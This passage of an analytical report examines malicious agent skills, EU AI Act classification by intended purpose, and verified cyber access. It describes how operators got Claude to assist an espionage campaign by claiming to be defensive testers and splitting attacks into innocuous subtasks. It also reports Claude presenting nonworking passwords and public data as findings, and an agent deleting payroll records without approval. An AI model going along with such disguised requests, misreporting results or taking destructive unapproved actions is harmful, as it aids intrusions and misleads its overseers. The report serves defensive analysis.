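Some of the variation comes from definitions. Pandey and colleagues counted suspicious skills as well as clearly malicious ones, and about a third of their cases across both marketplaces were hacking tools, which can have legitimate uses. The base rate also depends on when it is measured, because one busy attacker can change it within days. Without the main campaign, Koi's first audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.2%.

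OpenClaw responded in February by having VirusTotal scan every skill publishers upload. Skills that look safe get automatic approval and suspicious ones carry a warning, according to Verma (2026), in *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps*. OpenClaw called the scanning "one layer" of defence and appointed an outside security adviser. It has since started working with the chip company NVIDIA to document what each skill does and run NVIDIA's scanner on all of them. Some malicious skills still got through, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one that had evaded both VirusTotal and ClawHub's own review system.

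### Malicious skills and vulnerable ones

Liu and colleagues did a much larger search for malicious skills, collecting 98,380 from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp, in January 2026. Software flagged 4,287 with suspicious patterns in their code or instructions. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment baited with fake access keys, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. One publisher was responsible for 85 of them, each imitating a different brand. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

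Most of the other 605 suspicious skills were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security testing programs. They needed to handle passwords to work, and a reviewer who ignored their stated purpose could easily have mistaken them for programs that steal passwords.

The 0.16% is a minimum. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that about eight were attacks their tests had missed, which suggests about 80 in the whole group. Another 93% of the 413 had dormant features that did not activate during the one-minute test. They did not run the 94,093 skills that contained no suspicious patterns.

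Vulnerable skills are far more common than malicious ones. Their developers may mean no harm, but a flaw could let someone else cause it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills from the same two marketplaces a month earlier and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, according to *SkillProbe* (2026). That is about 160 times the confirmed rate of malicious skills. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), the security company Snyk reported that 13.4% of 3,984 skills had a critical security issue, but it confirmed only 76 malicious payloads.

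Pandey and colleagues also rated how much harm each skill could do with the access it used. Of the 1,621 skills rated high or critical, 1,306 showed no sign of malice. A marketplace that checked only whether the author was lying would pass about four-fifths of these skills.

### How often the description and the code disagree

Liu and colleagues found that 115 of the 157 malicious skills (73%) did something their public documentation gave no reason to expect. They consider comparing documentation with behaviour the best single way to detect malicious skills, arguing that honest developers have no reason to hide what a skill does. But honest developers also leave behaviour out of their documentation by accident.

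Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 tool servers written in Python and used a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. Because the model's answer could depend on the wording of the question, they asked it once whether the description and code matched and once whether they conflicted, then had it resolve any disagreement between its answers. It found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.9% of the total and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had descriptions. Mismatched tools appeared on 35% of the servers.

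The most common problem, found in 35% of the mismatches, was a description that promised more than the code could do. About a quarter were mainly undeclared side effects, such as changing files or using far more computing power than a user would expect. Some mismatches had serious consequences. For example, one tool claimed to convert PDF files on the user's own computer but uploaded them to an outside service. Shi and colleagues did not establish how many developers meant to deceive anyone, and outdated documentation or unfinished features could explain many mismatches.

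The true rate is probably somewhat higher than 11.2%. The researchers checked 200 flagged tools and 200 passed ones by hand and found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. At that miss rate, the 15,123 passed tools would include nearly 380 missed mismatches. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the overall rate to about 13%. It also implies that the system finds about 83% of mismatches, compared with the 97% that the researchers calculated from their evenly divided sample.

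As with wrong privacy labels in app stores, a mismatch alone is weak evidence of bad intent. If 0.16% of add-ons are malicious, and 73% of the malicious ones and 11% of the others have a mismatch, only about 1% of mismatched add-ons are malicious. This calculation combines a study of skills with a study of tools, and the two defined a mismatch differently. If 35% of harmless add-ons had a mismatch, as the rate for whole servers suggests, only about 0.3% of mismatched add-ons would be malicious.

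A mismatch between an add-on's description and what it does can matter even when it is unintentional, because the agent will still act on the description. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling a Roku television device, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill does what it claims, but it can also take commands through the messaging app Telegram. The maintainer didn't properly disclose this, and nothing clearly limits who can send the commands. ClawHub rated the skill suspicious, which seems right, since a stranger might be able to send it commands even if the maintainer meant no harm.

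An accurate description doesn't make an add-on safe either. ClawHub rated another skill malicious for openly promoting ways to get past websites' bot defences. Comparing its description with its behaviour would have revealed no mismatch.

### What the marketplaces check

The table compares three skill marketplaces, based on accounts by Koc, Pandey, Liu and their colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, and *Context Matters* (2026).

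| | ClawHub | skills.sh | skillsmp |
|---|---|---|---|
| How skills arrive | Publishers upload or link to them | The site indexes outside code repositories | The site indexes public code repositories |
| Publisher identity | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified |
| Automated scanning | Three scanners, then an AI verdict | Security audits shown on the site | Scan at installation |
| Declared permissions | Optional and unchecked | Optional | Optional and unchecked |
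| Removal | Takedown process for skills rated malicious | One known fake still listed in late November | Removed all 136 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported |

ClawHub has become stricter about publishers' names, though not necessarily about their identities. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, an AI-written news brief, reports that 23 skills had names that made them look like official OpenClaw products. Nobody found malicious code in them, but ClawHub reportedly tightened its naming rules in June 2026 and removed all 23 within days.

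It is less clear whether ClawHub makes every skill wait for a scan. Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation, describe checks that a skill must pass before it appears in the catalogue. Pandey and colleagues found no mention of a mandatory review before publication in ClawHub's documentation, which may be out of date.

Permissions are much weaker than on a phone, where an app can't use the camera without permission. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but Pandey and colleagues explain that the list doesn't limit what the skill can do. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes the prompts asking the user to approve each use. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills whose settings the researchers could read listed any tools, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. The share of incomplete lists was 88% on ClawHub and 31% on skillsmp. Tool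 servers have a similar gap. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of the tools on the 400 servers tested lacked the optional safety labels.

Because publishers provide so little reliable information, the marketplaces depend heavily on scanners, some of which take the stated purpose into account. An audit on skills.sh (2026) flagged a skill meant to manage other skills because it relied on an outside program that nobody could verify. On ClawHub, however, the scanners rarely agree. Koc and colleagues found that 82% of flagged skills had a flag from only one of the three scanners. NVIDIA's scanner, which looks for excessive access and poor disclosure, flagged 75% of the skills that ClawHub rated suspicious but only 7% of those it rated malicious. VirusTotal, which looks mainly for known malware, flagged 73% of those rated malicious.

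*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which needed a closer look. The best scanner, based on a language model, flagged 61% of those, VirusTotal 25% and a scanner for suspicious code patterns 22%. About a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged also needed a closer look. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills that had not changed since March, so they may not hold for the whole marketplace. A skill that needs a closer look is also not necessarily malicious.

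Few skills are likely to get that closer look. ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in the three months to June, and its own system rated nearly 38% of skills suspicious. Reviewing those 25,504 skills at ten minutes each would take more than two years of full-time work. Users also can't easily use the warning to choose between skills, because it appears on more than a third of them.

A skill can also change after it passes a marketplace's scan. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had copied skills and only later added code to steal passwords and keys. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. An honest publisher's skill can also become dangerous if someone tampers with outside software it depends on. Among the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that depended on outside software,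 99% left the exact version of at least one component unspecified. A tampered version of that component can change what the skill does without any edit by its publisher, so a marketplace that rescans skills only when their publishers update them will miss the change.

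## The EU AI Act: classifying systems by intended purpose

Add-on marketplaces mostly let publishers describe their products as they like. EU law also leaves the description of an AI system to its seller, but the seller's legal duties depend on that description.

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by what they are for, which it calls their "intended purpose". A system's provider (roughly, the company that develops it and supplies it under its own name) has many more duties if the system is for choosing whom to hire than if it is for correcting spelling.

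### Whose purpose counts

*Article 3*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The evidence for it is the instructions for use, sales material, statements and technical documentation, all of which come from the provider. The customer's plans are not part of the definition.

A provider can't state whatever purpose it likes, because it also has to sell the product. A firm that wants recruiters as customers must tell them that its agent can sort CVs, and that advertisement is evidence of the agent's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses.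 Excluding them in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes them.

This makes a false label costly in the way Spence's argument requires. A firm that excludes hiring from its agent's intended purpose has to stop marketing to recruiters, which is a loss only if it wants their business. But the firm loses very little if customers work out for themselves that the agent can rank applicants.

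The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), consultation on the draft ran until July 23, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

### From banned uses to exempt ones

A provider first has to check whether the Act bans its system. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Legislators added the ninth in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. This ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

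The ninth ban does not depend only on intended purpose. A provider also breaks it by selling a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The legislators evidently thought a provider's description was too weak a test for this harm, and calling the product a "fashion photo editor" would be no defence. Purpose still decides whether deployers break the ban, because they do so only if they use a system in order to make such images.

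If the system is not banned, the provider checks whether it is high-risk. One high-risk category covers AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, such as software for robot-assisted surgery. The other covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission says in its draft that only the intended purpose determines whether a system falls under Annex III, and that adding a human reviewer makes no difference. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements such as those for accuracy and human oversight, and must monitor the systems after sale.

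Providers can exempt a system on the list if it does one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review
- preparing for an assessment

Software that scans visa files and sorts the pages into fixed folders could qualify for an exemption, but software that labels the pages "useful" or "less useful" could not, because the label might influence the visa decision. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability or performance at work.

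No official has to approve an exemption in advance. The provider writes an assessment and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The 2026 amendment kept the registration but removed two items from the form, including a short summary of the provider's reasons. The database therefore shows which exemption a provider claims but not why, and the claim may not have been checked, as is also true of privacy labels in app stores.

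Article 3 also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse. A provider whose system is not high-risk has no duty under Article 9 to assess a dangerous misuse, even one it foresees. The Commission's draft partly addresses this by treating foreseeable high-risk uses of a broadly marketed product as part of its intended purpose.

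### An office agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software firm sells an office agent that summarises documents, drafts emails and fills in spreadsheets. An employer connects it to the recruitment inbox and tells it to rank the applicants. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from the industry group AAIF, uses a similar example to show that an agent's classification can change when its task changes.

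The Act does not ban ranking applicants, but Annex III lists recruitment and selection. The employer could not claim an exemption, because ranking applicants means using personal data to evaluate their suitability for a job, which is profiling. Having a manager approve the final shortlist would not change the classification either.

Who is responsible depends on what the software firm has said about its product. Under Article 25(1)(c), a company becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk in a way that makes the system high-risk. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but must normally give the new one documentation, technical access and information about known faults. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system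 into a high-risk one. The table combines these rules with the Commission's draft guidelines.

| What the software firm's materials say | Was the agent already high-risk? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is for processing invoices; they don't mention high-risk uses | No | The employer, with the firm's help |
| The agent is for office work, and customers must not use it for hiring or any other high-risk purpose | No | The employer, without the firm's help |
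| The agent can do any office task | Yes | The software firm |
| The terms exclude hiring, but an advertisement shows the agent choosing candidates | Yes | The software firm |

The firm could still dispute the last two rows. Article 25(1)(c) applies to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", and a firm that misjudged its own marketing won't have classified its agent as high-risk. The firm might therefore argue that the employer had become the provider.

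The case in the second row is likely to be common. The employer has to document an agent it did not build, and the firm that built it need not help. A careful employer would avoid this by buying a product designed for hiring, but others may never find out that they have become providers.

This also affects how many companies have to comply. If 10,000 employers use the agent and 2% of them rank applicants with it (both figures are invented), a firm that accepted responsibility would have to make one product comply. If the firm excluded hiring, each of the 200 employers would have to do that work itself, most of them with less expertise than the firm and no access to its code.

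It is also unclear how much an employer must do to count as modifying the intended purpose. Connecting the agent permanently to the recruitment inbox probably counts. A manager who pastes ten CVs into the agent one afternoon and asks which is best does something similar on a much smaller scale. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify the threshold.

### Why general-purpose agents strain the scheme

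Intended purpose is easiest to apply to a product with one job. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that intended purpose can be harder to discern for general-purpose and agentic systems. An employee can turn an office agent into a recruitment tool with one sentence, then give it a different task an hour later.

Lawyers have argued over whether the provider of such a system intends every use that it allows. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, maintains that providers could say that failing to prevent a high-risk use is different from designing a system specifically for it. On that view, most of the responsibility would pass to deployers. The Commission's draft rejects this argument for providers that market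 a system for all uses without exclusions. Providers can still pass most of the responsibility to deployers by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials, and many probably will.

The Commission has not proposed a separate category for agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk help site, acknowledges that people use the term "agent" inconsistently. *Agents and the EU Act*, by the security company Netskope, quotes the site as concluding that the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models "are sufficient to cover AI agents", so the existing rules apply.

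The draft guidelines prevent a provider from avoiding the high-risk rules by dividing work among several agents. For example, an employer might use one agent to extract details from CVs, a second to score them and a third to draft rejection emails. Taken alone, the first might qualify as performing a narrow procedural task, but the Commission would assess all three as a single system because together they serve a high-risk purpose. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, called this clarification "particularly helpful" as agentic systems become more common. Someone still has to identify the combined purpose.

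The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the LLMs inside most agents, depend on a model's capabilities rather than its intended purpose. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around the moment a product enters the market. It is therefore unclear how regulators can use their powers over a model that is still in testing, even if it has already affected real systems.

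### The timetable after the 2026 changes

The 2026 amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The dates below come from the amendment and from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| August 2, 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of those already in application |
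| December 2, 2026 | The ninth prohibition |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2, 2027) |

The delay happened partly because technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

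The employer in the example therefore doesn't yet have a provider's duties, because the delayed rules include both the high-risk classification and Article 25. Other laws already apply to it, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several that providers of agents must follow, including data protection law. Even after December 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030.

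Because of the delay, there is also no enforcement record to show how often providers classify their systems correctly, or whether systems in the high-risk category cause more harm than those outside it.

### The case for and against

Classifying by purpose makes sense because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. In one of the Commission's examples, a border gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. This only confirms that the traveller owns the passport, so the gate is not high-risk. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it becomes a remote identification system, which is on the Annex III list. A regulator who looked only at the camera and the face-matching software might see little difference between the two gates.

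Classifying systems by purpose also lets the law leave most AI alone. A firm that makes a spelling checker, for example, can see that its product isn't on the list. The Act uses intended purpose mostly to decide which safeguards a system needs, not to catch people who mean harm, and stated purpose works best for sorting honest people into broad groups in this way.

But high-risk status is expensive, so a provider with a borderline product has a financial reason to describe it narrowly or claim an exemption. Horion thinks the classification system "combines flexibility with accountability", because providers must be able to justify their decisions. That accountability depends on authorities examining the justifications. The threat of a fine helps deter deliberate misclassification but does less to prevent honest misunderstandings of the rules.

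A deeper problem is that a correct classification can miss serious harm. When the accountant's agent deleted two hundred people's payroll records, it was doing an ordinary office job that is not on the Annex III list, and nobody had mislabelled it or changed its purpose. The list covers uses that affect people's safety and rights in eight areas. The Commission can propose additions, but they would not help much here, because the danger came from the agent's ability to delete records without asking, and an agent with almost any purpose could have that ability.

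### Two designs that look beyond the label

US regulators consider a broader range of evidence about purpose when they decide whether a product is a medical device and which uses they have to review. Federal regulations (21 CFR 801.4) define intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intent from their claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, which can include a company's knowledge that people are using the product for something it never advertised. Since 2021, however, the rule has stated that the FDA will not treat a company as intending an unapproved use of an authorised device solely because the company knows that doctors use the device that way.

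The same approach applies to drugs. In *United States v. Travia* (2001), prosecutors accused several people of selling balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert. The sellers had put no claims on the balloons, but the court accepted that the setting could show what the gas was for.

A similar rule for AI would make it harder for the software firm to avoid responsibility by excluding hiring. If the firm had built in a template for scoring CVs, or knew that hundreds of customers were ranking applicants, a regulator could use those facts against it. The Commission's draft partly does this by considering a system's capabilities and how the provider positions it in the market. The main drawback of the US approach is that a company can't be certain in advance what a regulator will infer. Using a company's knowledge as evidence also discourages it from finding out what its customers are doing,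 when that information could help it prevent harm.

Singapore's IMDA framework for agentic AI deals with the payroll problem more directly. Under it, an organisation weighs the agent's access, its autonomy and how reversible its actions are, as well as the use case.

| | AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that ranks applicants but can only read CVs | High-risk | Sensitive use and data, but limited powers |
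| An agent that tidies client records and can delete them without approval | Not high-risk | Ordinary use, but broad powers and possibly irreversible mistakes |

The second agent could do a lot of damage, and only Singapore's framework would draw attention to it. Use case still matters, though, because the first agent could treat thousands of applicants unfairly without changing any files.

Singapore's framework is voluntary, and organisations assess their own agents, so a careless or dishonest organisation could give wrong answers. But some of those answers are much easier to check than a purpose. To find out whether an agent can delete client records, an auditor can look at its permissions or have it try to delete a test record.

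## Cyber operations presented as security testing, and the turn to verified access

An auditor can test whether an agent is able to delete a record, but not whether the person directing it has the right to delete it. In computer security, that right is often the only difference between honest work and crime. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. A tester may run the same programs against the same server as an intruder, but with the owner's permission. In 2025, a group of hackers exploited this similarity by telling an AI agent that they were testers.

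### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. (China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.) The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

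The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was taking part in defensive testing. This was misdescription, because both claims were lies. They also used benign framing. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine security work, and the copy that received it could not see the rest of the operation.

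Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attack and deciding which data to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, which slowed the operators down because they had to check its results.

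The operators' story worked for a while, but the sustained nature of the attack eventually exposed them. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the operation, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed.

Monitoring therefore detected the attacks that the group had presented as security testing, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. It is also hard to tell an attack from a test by its activity. At its peak, the group's software sent several requests a second, far more than a person could, but an honest testing firm that uses agents could work just as fast. The firm could also have 30 clients at once, though unlike the hackers, it could produce a contract with each of them.

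### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Some security researchers thought the report was exaggerated. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt". According to CyberScoop, Kevin Beaumont criticised its lack of transparency and said existing tools could already do what it described. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that he also criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would help other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them.

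Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells Claude to defenders and ends the report by urging security teams to adopt AI. Without more evidence, outsiders can't check the estimate of 80 to 90%. But the basic account is plausible. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had built a similar system earlier in 2025, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Anthropic also agrees with Beaumont about the tools. The group relied overwhelmingly on free programs that penetration testers use every day, so a list of its software would not have exposed it either.

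Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, raises a different objection in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He refuses to believe that attackers can get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can", and asks why the models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time. One possible answer is that honest researchers ask openly for an attack program and are refused, while attackers disguise what they are doing. If so, a safeguard that reacts to wording mostly obstructs the people it should help.

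The dispute over Claude's autonomy matters less for judging stated purposes. Even if Claude did only half the work, a false purpose still helped the group get assistance that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse. That conclusion rests on Anthropic's account of what the operators told Claude.

### Why the wording of a request reveals so little

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might ask this to fix the code, but a thief with a stolen copy might make the same request, including the word "my", so as to attack the company that wrote it.

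O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that finding a security flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. This may overstate the similarity, because in OpenAI's tests GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. But defenders sometimes need exploits too. For example, after a company installs a security update, a tester may run an exploit to confirm that the exploit no longer works. OpenAI used such a request to show how GPT-5.5 treats different customers. The user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw, and the standard version either flagged the conversation as risky or declined to write the exploit. An attacker could send the same request, hoping to break into companies that had not yet installed the update.

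Asking users to explain themselves would do little to identify attackers. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the exploit, 10 of them attackers, and 90% of each group say the system's owner has authorised the test. Of the 900 people who say this, 9 are attackers, or 1%, the same share as before. If the model then starts helping only people who claim authorisation, all 10 attackers will claim it, while 99 honest testers who didn't think to mention it will be refused. The attackers' share of those who get help rises to 1.1%.

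The evidence that would show whether a security test is authorized, such as a contract with the system's owner, is outside the conversation. AI companies have tried to address this by judging how much harm an answer could do, whoever receives it, or by finding out who is asking.

### Safe-completion training: judging the answer

OpenAI took the first approach in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) begins with two requests to o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was phrased slightly more suspiciously. OpenAI had trained o3 to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent, so a change of wording was enough to change the outcome.

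The replacement, safe-completion training, has two stages. In the first, the researchers add OpenAI's written safety policy to a prompt, and a model reasons about the policy before it answers. Another model discards unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer. The new model learns to choose between three responses: a full answer, general guidance that leaves out operational detail, or a polite refusal that suggests a safer alternative.

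In the second stage, the model practises on more prompts and receives a reward for each answer. Other models score the answer from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and for helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is the product of the two:

*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer can score high on helpfulness without doing what the user asked, for example by explaining a risk clearly or offering a useful alternative. The invented scores below show how this could happen when a user requests an exploit.

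| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working exploit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| An explanation of the flaw and how to install the update | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The third answer scores by far the highest, and the model can give it without working out whether the user is a security tester or a thief.

OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Intent now matters only when a user says outright that they want to hurt someone, in which case the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give anyone else. This is sensible, but it misses people who hide what they are planning.

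Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, taking four answers to each. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so the training may not explain the whole difference. They therefore trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The one with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and openly malicious ones. Among the malicious prompts, it did slightly worse on requests for help with wrongdoing, though they think the extra failures were probably less serious.

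Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They did not see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgement.

| Models compared | Answers rated safe | Judged the more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: refusal training / safe-completion | 87% / 90% | 30% / 53% |
| o3 / GPT-5 | 85% / 90% | 32% / 56% |

Helpfulness improved much more than safety. This is still a good result, because a screen that helps honest users more without helping harmful ones raises fewer false alarms.

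The unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the matched pair were equally safe on these prompts, and the one with safe-completion training was more helpful.

It is less clear how well this works for agents. A person who asks a question can learn something from a general answer, but an agent told to scan a server either scans it or doesn't. Judging each answer separately is also a poor defence against someone who divides an attack into pieces that each do little harm, as the hackers did in 2025. The researchers drew their prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use, so their results are weak evidence of how the method performs against a determined group with its own software.

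OpenAI's later models restrict some kinds of work for most customers, whatever reason the customers give. The general release of GPT-6 Astra will review code for security problems and fix them, but won't create exploits to demonstrate a flaw, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to relax some of the limits for trusted users.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests in testing, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from the same model and offers only to approved customers, completed 95%. Whether such a request succeeds therefore depends largely on what OpenAI knows about the customer.

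### What applicants must prove and what they get

OpenAI has argued that cyber tools are inherently dual-use and that access should depend on who is using them (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). It launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and announced in April that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products, and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three. The table shows both programmes as they stood at the start of December.

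| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking security updates |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Identity, security expertise and intended use | Advanced security tests and research into flaws |
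| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of their security work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of a genuine testing team or business, and strict security controls | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, and why the tier below is not enough | Testing systems such as power grids |

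The strongest evidence is the kind Anthropic requires for Red Team Access. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises testing services, employs at least two testers with recognised certificates and has done such work in the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check against an independent source, such as a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. As with Supermicro's question about data-centre space, an honest applicant should already have what is needed to meet these requirements.

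Approved customers still face restrictions. Companies with Daybreak Red need separate permission to use GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model that OpenAI released in November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of customers would get it at first, because of fears that it could supercharge cyberattacks. OpenAI allows approved customers to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic prohibits some activities at every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and still refuses any request with a stated malicious intent.

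Anthropic's programme also keeps its biology safeguards at every tier, so a verified penetration tester gets no extra help with virology. This makes sense, because a certificate in network testing is no evidence that someone can be trusted with a pathogen.

Both companies continue to monitor approved users. Anthropic requires them to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review the conversations that its software flags. It restricts the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock does not yet support this human review. Some organisations, however, are exempt from data retention and can still use the programme. They may have good reasons, such as confidential code, but the exemption could make it harder to detect the kind of sustained activity that exposed the hackers in 2025. OpenAI's approval does not include such an exemption, and a customer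 that has one must set up a separate safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber.

### How far identity can stand in for intent

Verification makes lying harder and riskier, so a verified claim to be a tester is somewhat stronger evidence than an unverified one. Someone with an anonymous account can claim to be a tester and lose little if the provider bans the account. A verified person who lies risks losing access under their own name and is much easier to investigate. A fake testing firm would have to wait a year, hire certified staff and find some genuine work, while a real firm has already done all this. But verification deters a lone criminal much more than a government intelligence agency, which could set up a convincing company or get one of its own people hired by an existing firm.

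Knowing who someone is also doesn't show what they will do next. An employee of a real testing firm could run an agent against a company that never hired the firm. Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this confirmation is itself a statement by the applicant.

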